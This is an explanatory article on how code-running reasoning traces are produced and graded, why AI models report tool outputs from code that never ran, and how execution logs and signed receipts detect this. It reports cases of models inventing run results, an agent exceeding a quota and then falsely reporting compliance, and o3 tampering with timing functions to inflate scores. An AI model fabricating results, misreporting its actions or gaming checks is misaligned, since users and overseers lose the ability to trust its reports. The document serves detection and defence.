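# Verifying chain-of-thought solutions that run code, and detecting fabricated tool outputs

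## How a solution with executed code is produced and graded

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. When given a mathematics problem, it can write out its reasoning before the answer, which is called chain of thought. But it also does arithmetic by predicting the next token, and it makes mistakes that a calculator would not. Many systems therefore let the model write a short program, run that program in an ordinary Python interpreter, and give the printed result back to the model. The resulting solution contains prose, code and printed results, with an answer at the end. The full record of the solution, as a reader sees it, is called a *trace*.

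Such traces appear in benchmark results, training data and the replies of commercial assistants. People tend to trust them more than plain prose, because a number printed by a computer looks as if somebody checked it. Whether a trace deserves that trust depends on how it was produced.

The example problem from here on is to count the integers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 15. A sound trace looks like this.

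> I will test every integer from 1 to 1000 and count those divisible by 3 or 5, leaving out the multiples of 15.

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0) and n % 15 != 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

```
401
```

> The loop found 401 such integers, so the answer is `\boxed{401}`.

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, and Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so the loop covers exactly 1 to 1000. The lone 401 under the program is the *output block*, the part of a trace that presents what the code printed. The box around the last number comes from a typesetting command that grading software uses to find the answer.

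Simple arithmetic confirms the result. Of the integers from 1 to 1000, 333 are multiples of 3, 200 are multiples of 5 and 66 are multiples of 15. Those 66 are included in both the 333 and the 200, and the question excludes them, so the count is 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401.

### The execution loop

Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, describe in unusual detail how such traces are produced. They had the open model Mixtral attempt each of about 14,400 problems many times, and built a dataset of 1.8 million solutions for training other models. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. In each solution, the tags `<llm-code>` and `</llm-code>` enclose a program, and `<llm-code-output>` and `</llm-code-output>` enclose its output. The software that runs the model's code and returns the results is the *harness*.

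1. The harness gives the model an instruction, five solved examples and the new problem.
2. The model writes some prose, then the opening code tag, a program and the closing code tag.
3. The closing tag is the signal. The harness halts the model, cuts out the text between the two tags and runs it in Python.
4. The harness adds the result to the text, between the two output tags.
5. The model resumes from the end of the lengthened text. It may write another program, or finish with a boxed answer.

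For the dataset, Toshniwal and colleagues allowed at most three programs per solution and stopped at any execution error. Of the solutions, 81.7% contain one code block, about 2% contain two or more, and the remaining 16.4% contain none.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, write the same loop as three equations. Let *q* be the problem, *h*ₜ everything in the trace before program number *t*, *f* the model and *I* the interpreter. Then

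- *c*ₜ = *f*(*q*, *h*ₜ): the model writes a program;
- *r*ₜ = *I*(*c*ₜ): the interpreter returns a result;
- *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ∪ *c*ₜ ∪ *r*ₜ: program and result both join the history.

The last equation creates a problem for the reader, because the model and the harness write into one stream of text and nothing in it marks who wrote what. The output tags are ordinary characters, so a model that has seen thousands of them can write an opening output tag, the number 401 and a closing tag, and the trace will look exactly as it would after a real run. The harness may well record which text came from where, in an execution log or in memory, but the trace does not show it. Bai and colleagues need this information because they leave the interpreter's text out of the calculation when they train the model.

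*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that a model with an interpreter can reach solutions that a model without one practically cannot. The proof also helps show how strongly an output suggests that code ran. It uses a trace whose middle part is the output of a function that returns *m* random-looking bits. A model with the tool gets those bits by calling the function. A model without it has to guess, so its probability of producing the same trace is only 2⁻ᵐ times as large. That factor is practically zero for a long output, but the answer to the counting problem lies between 0 and 1000, about ten bits, so a blind guess would be right roughly once in a thousand tries. A model could also do better than a blind guess, because it can easily work out 333 + 200 − 132 in plain text. A short, predictable output is therefore weak evidence that any code ran.

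A malfunction can also prevent code from running. Bai and colleagues compare two ways of triggering the interpreter. In the common one, the harness waits for a stop marker, which in their example opens an output block. If the model finishes its program but doesn't produce the marker immediately, the harness may fail to run the code, and the model keeps writing. They preferred to trigger execution when the model completes a well-formed code block. Toshniwal and colleagues found a related defect, programs with an opening tag but no closing tag, and deleted those solutions from the dataset.

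### From program-aided prompting to built-in interpreters

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, credit the idea to two 2023 papers, *PAL* (program-aided language models) by Gao and colleagues and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Chen and colleagues. In both, the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter does the calculations. Later systems, such as *ToRA* by Gou and colleagues (2024), alternated prose and code so that the model could look at a result before deciding what to do next. This is called tool-integrated reasoning, and the trace above is a minimal example. More recently, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work this way. The model attempts many problems with a live interpreter, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

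The large commercial models now come with a built-in interpreter. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a guide whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, describes a model that writes Python, runs it in an isolated virtual machine and, if the program fails, can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works. These services divide their replies into separate parts. Google's *Eksekusi kode*, the Indonesian edition of its guide, describes separate parts for prose, code and execution results. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* puts each command and its result in separate blocks with a shared identifier. The result block also has a field for error messages and a code for success or failure.

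That separation helps anyone who receives the raw reply, because the service, not the model, fills in the result part. The separation is lost when someone pastes the reply into a document or a spreadsheet of evaluation results. A number in the model's prose that only looks like output can then appear next to output from executed code, with nothing to distinguish them.

The reader may also see only part of a run. According to xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, the service by default leaves out the output of its built-in tools, including code execution, because it can be large; the caller has to request it. In OpenAI's Java library, the code itself can be missing. *Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall* describes the code field as "The code to run, or null if not available". The model may also not have run any code. Anthropic lists simple arithmetic among the things Claude answers directly,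 and advises users to ask for a run explicitly in borderline cases. Claude could answer the counting problem with or without running code.

### The four links

For the output in a trace to count as evidence for the answer, four things have to be true.

1. The code ran. Some interpreter executed this program, and the trace does not merely contain it.
2. The code printed what the trace shows. A real run may have printed something else, or the output block may belong to an earlier version of the program.
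3. The program computes the answer from the problem. The one-line program `print(401)` runs without error and prints the right number, but it has counted nothing.
4. The result supports the conclusion. The printed number has to be the quantity that the question asks for, and the final sentence has to follow from it.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose the model wrote the loop above and typed 401 into the output block itself, without any interpreter running the code. The program is still correct and would print 401 if run, but the trace falsely shows that a run took place. Or suppose the loop ran with `range(1, 1000)`. It would leave out 1000, which is a multiple of 5 but not of 15, and print 400. The execution and output block would be genuine, but the program would solve a slightly different problem.

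Toshniwal and colleagues give an example of a solution that fails only at its last step. The problem asks for the 100th digit after the decimal point of 13/90 (0.1444...). The model wrote a suitable program, which printed 4, but in the next sentence the model gave the digit as 7.

### Final-answer grading

The usual way of scoring such solutions checks none of the four links. Grading software extracts the boxed answer, compares it with a reference answer, and marks the solution right or wrong. The share of problems it marks right is the *final-answer accuracy*. This score can depend on the grading script. When Toshniwal and colleagues ran their own script on ToRA's published outputs, the scores were about 2–3% below the reported ones. They suspect that ToRA used extra rules to find answers in the wrong format.

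The same test decides which solutions go into training sets and which ones reinforcement learning rewards. Toshniwal and colleagues kept a generated solution if it led to the correct answer, apart from some tidying of its form. Bai and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues use the same reward and say that it pushes the model towards correct solutions "via valid reasoning and code execution". But their reward function, *R*(*a*, *â*), depends only on the reference answer and the model's answer, not on the reasoning, the program or the output. It therefore encourages valid reasoning at most indirectly, because valid reasoning more often ends in the right answer.

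On the counting problem, four different traces get full marks because each gives 401 as its final answer. The first is the sound trace. The second has the same loop, but the model made up the output block. The third has a program that consists only of `print(401)`. In the fourth, the program prints 467 (the count with the multiples of 15 left in), but the model boxes 401 anyway.

Toshniwal and colleagues reproduce a solution whose answer is correct even though its program does not solve the problem. The problem, from MATH, gives the areas of two squares as 25:36 and asks for the ratio of their perimeters, which is 5:6 because perimeter scales with the square root of area. Without taking a square root, the model wrote down five fractions of its own choosing, including 5/6, had the program find the one closest to 25/36, and boxed it. As far as anyone can tell from the page, the code ran and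 printed what the trace shows. The method closely matches one of the five solved examples in the prompt, a multiple-choice question about medals where picking the nearest option was correct, but the squares problem had no options. Toshniwal and colleagues also found programs that printed an answer copied from a reference solution in the prompt.

They describe solutions with flawed reasoning as rare, but call this an anecdotal impression and leave filtering them out to future work. The flaws may not be spread evenly across problems. On MATH, they drew up to 896 solutions per problem, and for 1,324 of the 6,978 problems that yielded any correct answer, ten or fewer solutions were correct. When a model fails about 99 times in 100, flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer should make up a larger share of the successes than they do on easy problems, and a filter that checks only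 the answer keeps them all.

Final-answer grading takes little work and no human judgement, which makes it practical for 1.8 million solutions, far too many for people to read. A wrong answer shows that the solution failed somewhere, so the model rightly loses the mark for answering 7 in the decimal problem. But a correct answer doesn't establish that the code above it ever worked. Bai and colleagues report that even code that does not execute can contribute to a correct solution, because the failure prompts the model to reconsider.

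The imbalance shows in how researchers examine their results. Toshniwal and colleagues tested one of their trained models on 1,000 MATH problems and sorted all 584 wrong solutions by cause. Of these, 292 had faulty reasoning in the code, 189 had faulty reasoning in prose, 78 hit execution errors, and 25 ran out of time or permitted runs. They give no similar breakdown for the 416 solutions that the grader marked right.

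## Why models report output from code that never ran

A *fabricated output* is a result that a trace attributes to a tool that never returned it, such as the made-up 401 in the counting problem. To study fabrication, researchers need to be certain that no code ran. The easiest way is to use a model that has no interpreter. Any run it reports is invented, so they don't need to check a log.

### Models with no interpreter

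In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model had no code tool, but in 71 of more than 1,000 conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. A hosted model has no laptop, so these claims must be false. This count covers only the laptop claim, so it doesn't give the overall rate of invented runs. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, showed related behaviour.

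Earlier models did something similar with ordinary users. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) examines WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The chat service's source code shows that it gave the models no tools. O'Brien and colleagues used language models to search 11,429 English conversations containing Python for those in which the user seemed to expect an ability that the assistant lacked, then checked the candidates by hand. Of the 754 that remained after cleaning, 450 contained at least one such expectation, and in 84 the user asked the assistant to run code or to give the literal output of a run.

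One assistant answered "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and followed this with plausible output, while another told the user that it could not run the code. A text search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to" found an explicit correction in 30 of the 84 conversations (35.7%).

Some of the other 54 replies hedged or gave a likely output without claiming to have run anything. O'Brien and colleagues did not count the fabricated ones separately. They also selected conversations by what the user asked for, so the 84 leave out cases where the assistant volunteered an output. Several of those cases appeared among the requests for arithmetic. In one, a user pasted a table and asked for correlation coefficients with significance tests, and the assistant wrote a program and then listed values as "the output of this code".

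Another user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant wrote a program to try the combinations, followed by an output block with two answers: 30, 105, 248, 6 and 248, 101, 26, 14. Both add up to 389, but neither 6 nor 14 was in the user's list, so a program that only combines the listed numbers could not have printed them. A reader could have caught this without a log by comparing the output with the question.

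Most fabricated outputs are probably harder to catch. O'Brien and colleagues flagged 18 of the 84 conversations as possible coursework, and many of those involved short, textbook-style programs. A model can often predict what such a program prints, so the user gets the right output and has no reason to suspect that no code ran.

### Models with working tools

A model with a built-in interpreter can still claim to have run a program when it never called the interpreter. This claim is more believable than it was in WildChat because the user knows that the tool exists.

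System cards describe how developers tested a model before release. In the card for the released o3, OpenAI reports that the model invented facts about people at a rate of 0.33 on a test called PersonQA, against 0.16 for o1. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false, and says that the cause needs more research. PersonQA does not involve tools, but OpenAI also describes a false report about an action, from tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. An agent had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked, reported that it had stayed within the original limit.

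By 2026 OpenAI was measuring fabricated tool results as a separate category. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports large improvements on "fabricating tool results" in a sample that resembles real user traffic. But he says the changes across all categories look roughly neutral against a second baseline, labelled "resample". It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement is due to the new model.

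OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so their decline doesn't establish that invented results became rarer. OpenAI also automatically monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. Researchers outside the companies have begun to compare coding agents' final messages with their command logs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), for example, counts claims that tests passed among agents that ran no tests.

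*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects user complaints from the public issue tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can make several tool calls at once. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others, and their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice. According to the complaints, Opus 4.8 sometimes continued as though the missing results had arrived, for example by giving plausible command output or noting that a task was done. In one complaint, it also made up an instruction from the user. In another, it started describing results before the parallel tasks had finished.

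These user reports don't measure how often the fault occurs. Two of the issues had 15 and 11 reactions in early June 2026, which indicates that other users took an interest, but the reports don't count the cancelled calls that Opus 4.8 handled properly. yurukusa also sells a handbook on the problem and so has a financial interest in its being common. Still, the users describe a specific trigger, which someone with access to the harness could reproduce.

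### Summaries that turn partial output into results

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session coding agents replace the older part of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then works from the summary and no longer has the original output.

Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, describes a command in Claude Code that the system stopped because it ran too long. It returned exit code 143, which means the process received a termination signal. The command had already printed some lines, which the compaction summary recorded as confirmed results, and later sessions accepted them without checking. In an example from Vaughan's (2026) article of the same name, the summary listed two iterations as successful, but the output file contained eleven error responses and no successful entries. A session running Opus 4.6 inherited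 one such false confirmation from a session running Opus 4.7. Tamba describes four instances from 48 hours of work and makes no claim about how common they are.

In these cases a program did print the lines, but the summary presents partial output as a final result. Suppose the program for the counting problem printed its running count after every hundred integers, and the system stopped it at 500. The last line printed would be 200, the correct count up to that point. A summary that gives 200 as the program's result is wrong, because the program never returned 200 as its answer. An auditor who finds "200" in the log could easily miss the error unless the log also shows how the run ended.

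Other research suggests that unsupported summary entries cause agent runs to fail. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. Of the 44 failed runs, nine came from a scenario with an inconsistent reference solution. In 29 of the other 35, the failing action carried out a specific entry in a summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in earlier tool output, three contradicted it, and four were supported. Several runs shared a scenario, so the failures are not all independent. When each failure pattern is counted once per scenario, the failing action followed a summary entry in 15 of 19 cases.

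The analysis starts from failures, so it cannot show how often summaries contain unsupported entries that do no harm. It does explain that an agent would act on such an entry because the summary does not distinguish what a tool returned from what the summarising model inferred, and the agent treats both as facts. In *Slipstream* (2026), by Chen, Pan and colleagues, one summary replaced the correct answer to a search, "Tom Thumb", with an invented name, even though the agent had already confirmed the answer. The agent spent the rest of the session searching for the invented name.

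### Imitation of the format

One explanation for fabricated outputs is that models have read a great many real ones. A language model learns from a text by raising the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. For a trace with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

*L* = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *m*ₜ is 1 for a token the model should learn to write and 0 for one it should only read. Setting *m*ₜ to 0 is called masking. The output block is an obvious part to mask, because the harness writes it in a genuine trace.

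Toshniwal and colleagues mention in a footnote that they did not mask the code output during training. Their dataset has roughly 1.5 million solutions with at least one program, and models trained on these solutions learn to predict the output as well as the code. On a trace like the one for the counting problem, training would raise the probability of 401 after the opening output tag. This does no harm while the harness supplies the real result. If no harness is attached, or the harness misses the closing code tag, the model keeps writing, and the most likely continuation is an output block with a number in it.

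The footnote shows what the models learned from but doesn't measure how often they then invented output. To measure the effect, one could train the same model twice, once with masking and once without, then switch off the interpreter and count the output blocks each version writes. Masking might not remove the habit entirely, because models also read many programming tutorials and shared notebooks in their general training, and these print a program's output below the code. The "Output" blocks in WildChat look much like those in tutorials. Even o3's claim to have run code on a laptop could come from imitation, since people on programming forums mention doing this. That explanation is a guess, but it assumes nothing unusual about the model.

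Imitation does not fully explain why models invent output on some occasions and not others. In WildChat, models from the same family sometimes invented a run and sometimes said that they could not run code. Imitation alone also does not explain why a coding agent that normally waits for its results would sometimes write them itself.

### Filling an empty or ambiguous result

The complaints about cancelled calls suggest such a reason. The model has called a tool, but the harness has left the place for the result empty. In the model's training texts, a discussion of the result usually comes next, so on this account the model writes one and makes up the missing content.

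Some of the complaints fit this account well, because users reported fabricated output directly after a cancelled call. The complaints also suggest that an empty result alone is not enough to cause fabrication. According to yurukusa, users who switched back to Opus 4.7 said that the fabrication stopped or became much rarer. If so, the two models responded differently to the same kind of empty result. But nobody compared them on the same set of cancelled calls, and people who switch models after a bad experience may also change what they ask for.

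In WildChat conversations, users often gave the assistant a web address that it could not open, and the assistant guessed the contents. One user asked it to analyse a weather dataset at such an address, and it wrote a program that used columns called Month, Day and Hour. The file had a single timestamp column instead, and the program failed. When the user pasted the error, the assistant told them to check that the dataset had loaded correctly, and did not mention that it had guessed the column names.

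If models fill gaps with plausible text, they should do so more often where text can pass for the real thing. A text-only assistant can easily fake a number or a description of a web page, but not a picture, at least not very well. The correction rates in O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they do. The assistant explicitly said that it lacked the ability in 62.9% of the conversations where users wanted an image or another non-text output, compared with 35.7% for code execution, 25.9% for arithmetic, and 25.3% for reading web pages.

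O'Brien and colleagues point out a weakness in this comparison. For images, arithmetic and code execution, but not for web pages, they excluded conversations in which the user seemed content to receive a program instead. This exclusion raises the share of refusals among the remaining conversations, so it explains part of the gap between images and web pages. The difference between images and code execution is harder to attribute to the exclusion, because it applied to both.

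### Rewards for looking verified

A third explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards made-up output. If the reward depends on whether a solution looks checked, and nobody verifies that the code ran, then inventing the output is an easier way to earn the reward than running the code.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this kind of incentive under controlled conditions, though with verdicts on programs instead of tool outputs. They showed a small model a Python function and asked whether it was correct. The model could answer "BUGGY" and give an input that makes the function fail, which a program can confirm. It could also answer "CORRECT", which was rewarded without checking, so the model could bluff by giving that answer for a buggy function.

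Let *b* be the reward for the unchecked answer, *r* the reward for a valid counterexample, and *p* the probability that the model's counterexample is valid. Bluffing always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honest attempts should therefore persist when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. One of the code models started with *p* = 0.735, so if the reward for bluffing was 1, the reward for a valid counterexample had to be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36.

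The prediction held up fairly well in seven sets of experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov. Four used logic puzzles, two used code, and one let the model answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing. When the ratio was below 1, models usually collapsed into bluffing, but some escaped because their honest attempts improved during training. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with a real checker recovered, ending 68–85% honest. Four others received random rewards with the same initial average, and all four collapsed.

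Raising the reward for honesty also led both code models to mislabel correct programs. At a ratio of 3, they called about half of them buggy.

An invented output resembles the bluff if training rewards the appearance of a run, but final-answer grading rewards only the answer. When the calculation is long, a real run is usually much more likely than an invented one to lead to the right answer, so the reward favours running the code. On the counting problem, both are almost certain to lead to the right answer. GRPO, the training method that Bottman and Oblomkov used, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all eight attempts in a group end in 401, every reward equals the average, and training does nothing to discourage the attempt with the invented output. So on easy problems, models can fabricate outputs without being penalised, although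 final-answer grading doesn't necessarily train them to do so.

Rewards based on people's judgement of a whole reply may do more harm, since people can mistake a convincing reply for a correct one. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this kind of training made replies more convincing without making them more correct. OpenAI also reports in the o3 card that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, detected o3 trying to raise its score by illegitimate means in roughly 1% of its task runs. In one task that asked for a faster program, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. Such a time comes from executed code, so it isn't a fabricated output in the sense used here. The tampering makes the reward explanation more plausible for large models,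 but it doesn't show that rewards caused the invented runs.

### Why detection can leave intent open

The evidence does not give a single answer to whether models lie when they fabricate output. In one of their logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still recover the true answer after the model had learned to bluff, so the model had the information but gave the other answer. The summaries of stopped commands are quite different, since they repeat lines that a program really printed but omit that it never finished.

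Asking a model why it reported output from code that never ran is unlikely to settle the question, because its explanation is also generated text. When a WildChat user asked the assistant to call a random function, it reported that the function had returned 3. Several turns later, under pressure, it said that this number and another had been "purely hypothetical examples". Another user ran a script that the assistant had written to count a neural network's parameters, and got 6,565,536 where the assistant had given 7,155,072. The assistant explained that "Manual calculations are prone to human error". O'Brien and colleagues quote a Transluce report that describes o3 as elaborately justifying its fabrications when users confronted it.

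OpenAI reports in its o3 system card that automated monitors were substantially better at spotting safety-relevant behaviour when they could read the model's private reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. But most people who receive a trace never see that reasoning, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whether an output is fabricated depends only on what the tool returned, so someone judging the trace can reject it without knowing why the model wrote it. If the trace shows 401 and the harness has no record of a run that returned 401, the output is unsupported, whether the model was copying a tutorial, filling a gap or making up a result to earn reward. The developer needs to know the cause to fix it, because masking won't repair a harness that returns empty results, and a better harness won't change which behavior is rewarded.

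## Establishing that the code was executed

A harness can keep an *execution log*, its own record of the code it ran and the output it received. The model cannot write to this log, so a fabricated output has no matching entry. A reviewer compares the trace with the log to find out whether the code in the trace ran.

### Matching each output block to the log

1. List the output blocks in the trace, each with the program above it. Add any result that the prose attributes to a run, such as "running this gives 401".
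2. Find the log entry for each call. If the harness gives calls identifiers, use those. Otherwise look for the same program at the same place in the sequence.
3. Compare the logged program and output with those in the trace, character by character.
4. Check how the run ended: normally, with an error, or because the harness stopped it.
5. Look for log entries that the trace leaves out. The model may have run three versions of a program, got three different answers and shown only one.

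For the counting problem, the comparison could turn out as follows.

| Log entry for the call | Output block in the trace | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, printed 401 | 401 | The output is genuine |
| Finished, printed 400 | 401 | The trace misreports the run |
| Stopped at the time limit after printing 200 | 200 | The trace presents partial output as a result |
| No entry | 401 | The output is fabricated |
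| No entry | None | The code did not run, and the trace shows no result for it |

The last case can be harmless. *ToRL* (2025), which describes how to train models to use an interpreter, limits the number of calls per response because waiting for the interpreter leaves expensive processors idle. Past the limit, the system ignores requests to run code and the model has to finish in prose. A program written after that point has no log entry, which is a problem only if the model reports an output for it.

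Reviewers need to match both the call and the output in a trace to an actual run, because models are good at predicting what a program prints. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) found that four reasoning models could predict the results of 427 short programs without running them, with 85–98% accuracy. Matching only the call would miss a trace that shows 401 when the run printed 400.

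Some interpreters keep variables and imports from one call to the next. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that does this. A program can then be just `print(count)`, with output that depends on code from earlier calls. The reviewer has to match those calls too, in order. If the model ran the counting loop twice without resetting `count`, the genuine output would be 802.

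Fabricated results are easier to overlook when they appear in prose. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, describes a failure in which the model says it cannot call a tool, assumes what the tool would return, and then treats the assumption as fact. The annotation rule is to search for phrases such as "I will pretend" and then look for a real tool message matching the assumed call. A message counts as real if it has an explicit tool header, so the check works only if the model cannot write that header itself.

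### Keeping the model from writing results

The harness should halt the model as soon as it finishes writing a program. Otherwise the model may write an output block before any real output exists.

Once the model has written a tool call, only the harness should write the result. In *ToolRL* (2025), software inserts the results of tool calls into an observation field in the dialogue history. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes two connected language models, one of which operates the tools. When that model writes `calc(564*848)`, the system evaluates the expression and inserts `=478272;` into the model's text in place of whatever the model would have predicted. It inserts the output of Python programs in the same way.

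The harness also has to reject results that the model writes itself. It can halt the model when the model generates the marker that opens an output block. If there is an unexecuted program above the marker, the harness runs it and supplies the real result. Otherwise, it removes the marker and returns an error. A program can also print the closing marker, which would make the rest of its output look like the model's prose. The harness can prevent this by altering any markers in the printed text before adding it to the trace.

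These precautions matter less if results arrive in separate messages. Chat systems label each message with its sender's role, such as user, assistant or tool. If only the harness can create tool messages, an output block that the model invents stays in an assistant message, where a reviewer can see that the model wrote it. A system that keeps everything in one stream can record the source of each token instead. The systems in *ToRL* and *The Bicameral Model* already need this information to mask tool output during training, so they would only have to save it with the trace.

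Failed calls need their own log entries. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that passes messages between an agent and its tools and records how each call ended. The program distinguishes calls that succeed, calls that run and fail, calls that the tool server rejects before running them, and calls during which the server crashes. In a test with ten calls of each kind, it classified all 40 correctly. Separating failed runs from rejected calls is useful for code, because a program that divides by zero has run, whereas a request with a missing parameter may never reach the interpreter.

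When a server rejects a call with an unfamiliar error code, Maxwell's program records the call as executed but failed. This is cautious when checking whether an action succeeded, since a failed call cannot support a claim of success. But it can give a false positive when checking whether the code ran at all, because the log may list a refused call as executed.

The complaints about Claude Code suggest that a model may invent a result even after an explicit error, but the error still gives the reviewer a log entry that contradicts the invented result.

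The harness should save the raw output and how the run ended before any summary replaces them. In Tamba's case of the stopped command, the exit code in the original record would have shown that the command never finished.

### Signed receipts

A reviewer who gets a log from someone else also needs to know that nobody has changed it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software running the tools create a signed receipt for every call. The receipts use SHA-256, a hash function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that give the same number.

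For the counting program, the receipt would contain a unique identifier, the name of the tool, a hash of the program and a hash of its output. It would also contain the time and duration of the call, a count of results and some facts extracted from the output. Basu's example is an email search, where the count is the number of messages and the facts include the sender's name. The harness then computes a signature:

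signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp, secret key)

HMAC is a standard method of combining a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can compute the correct value. The model receives the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. Without the key, it cannot produce a valid receipt for a run that did not happen, even if it writes "401" and makes up an identifier.

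To check a claimed result, the software looks up the identifier. If no receipt has that identifier, the model invented the call. If one does, the software recomputes the signature to confirm that the signed fields are intact, then compares the claim with the receipt. For a trace with code, it can hash the program and the output block and compare the hashes with those in the receipt.

The hashes match only if both sides hash exactly the same bytes. Python's `print` adds a line break after 401, so hashing the three digits alone gives a different hash. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) gives the example of the word "hello", whose hash depends on whether the quotation marks are included. Without an agreed rule about what to hash, a reviewer could mistake a genuine output for a forgery. The document is an individual's proposal to the Internet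 Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it has no official status.

HMAC uses the same key to create and check a signature. This is fine when the organisation that runs the harness also checks the receipts, but an outside reviewer with the key could forge them. Maxwell and xkumakichi instead use Ed25519 signatures, which are created with a private key, so reviewers need only a public key that can verify receipts but not sign them. Maxwell also keeps the private key outside the agent's process, in case the model runs code that searches for it.

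Basu's system checks claims in prose as well as tool calls. It adds an instruction for the model to label each claim by its source (direct tool output, inference, outside source, etc.) and cite a receipt. Between 85% and 92% of responses complied, depending on the model, and the system treats the rest as unsupported. The labels help catch inferences that the model presents as tool output, but the system can find invented calls and wrong counts without them.

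### How well receipts catch false claims

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. Six hundred were clean, and the other 1,200 contained planted errors, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response, within Basu's stated limit of 15.

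The results are not fully consistent. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, which is about the average of the rates for the four languages. But the rates for the six equally common error types average only about 87%, although both sets of figures cover the same 1,200 scenarios. The system also missed about 12 of the 200 invented calls. It is unclear why, since Basu describes this check as a simple lookup in which a made-up identifier has no receipt.

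The design also has a mistake. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed list of signed fields does not include the count or the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still verify. The model can't access the stored receipts, so this doesn't help it fabricate results, but it matters to anyone who receives the receipts as a file. That person can still check the count against the raw output, if the harness kept it, because the signature covers the output's hash. Signing every field that a reviewer relies on would be simpler. The signature in xkumakichi's format covers ten fields, including whether the call succeeded and how it failed.

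Planted errors are also probably easier to find than real ones. Basu created a wrong count by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" in a correct response, and acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

Maxwell ran a smaller test on replies that two models wrote after real tool calls, some of which were set up to fail. The checker flagged 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones. In seven of those 13, the model had correctly reported that it tried something and failed. Without the receipts, the checker flagged just as many bad replies but 24 sound ones, so in this test the receipts only reduced false alarms. The sample was small, at 60 replies, and Maxwell founded the company that publishes the checker's models.

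Both tests are difficult mostly because the reviewer has to work out what a sentence claims. An output block is easier to check because its fixed format lets the reviewer compare it directly with the log. Requiring every result to appear in an output block therefore makes review more reliable, although the reviewer still has to check that the prose agrees with the block.

### Tying a receipt to one answer

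A genuine receipt can be attached to an answer from a different run. Suppose a model solves the counting problem twice. The first program uses `range(1, 1001)` and prints 401. The second uses `range(1, 1000)` and prints 400, but the model's final answer is still 401. If someone attaches the first run's receipt to the second solution, the signature is valid and the receipt's output matches the final answer, even though the second run printed 400.

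Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by connecting each claim to the run that produced it. Their receipt records which event in the run contains the claim and at which characters it starts and ends. A verifier cuts out that piece of text and checks that it is the claim. The receipt also contains a combined hash, which, apart from a fixed label at the front, is

*D* = SHA256(*E* ‖ *h* ‖ *p* ‖ *R* ‖ *M*)

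The symbol ‖ means joining the parts. *E* is a hash of all the events in order, up to and including the answer, *h* is a hash of the claim, and *p* is the claim's position. *R* is a hash of the references to the evidence, and *M* is a hash of a description of the run and its sources. In the example, the second run has different events, so *E* is different and the combined hash no longer matches.

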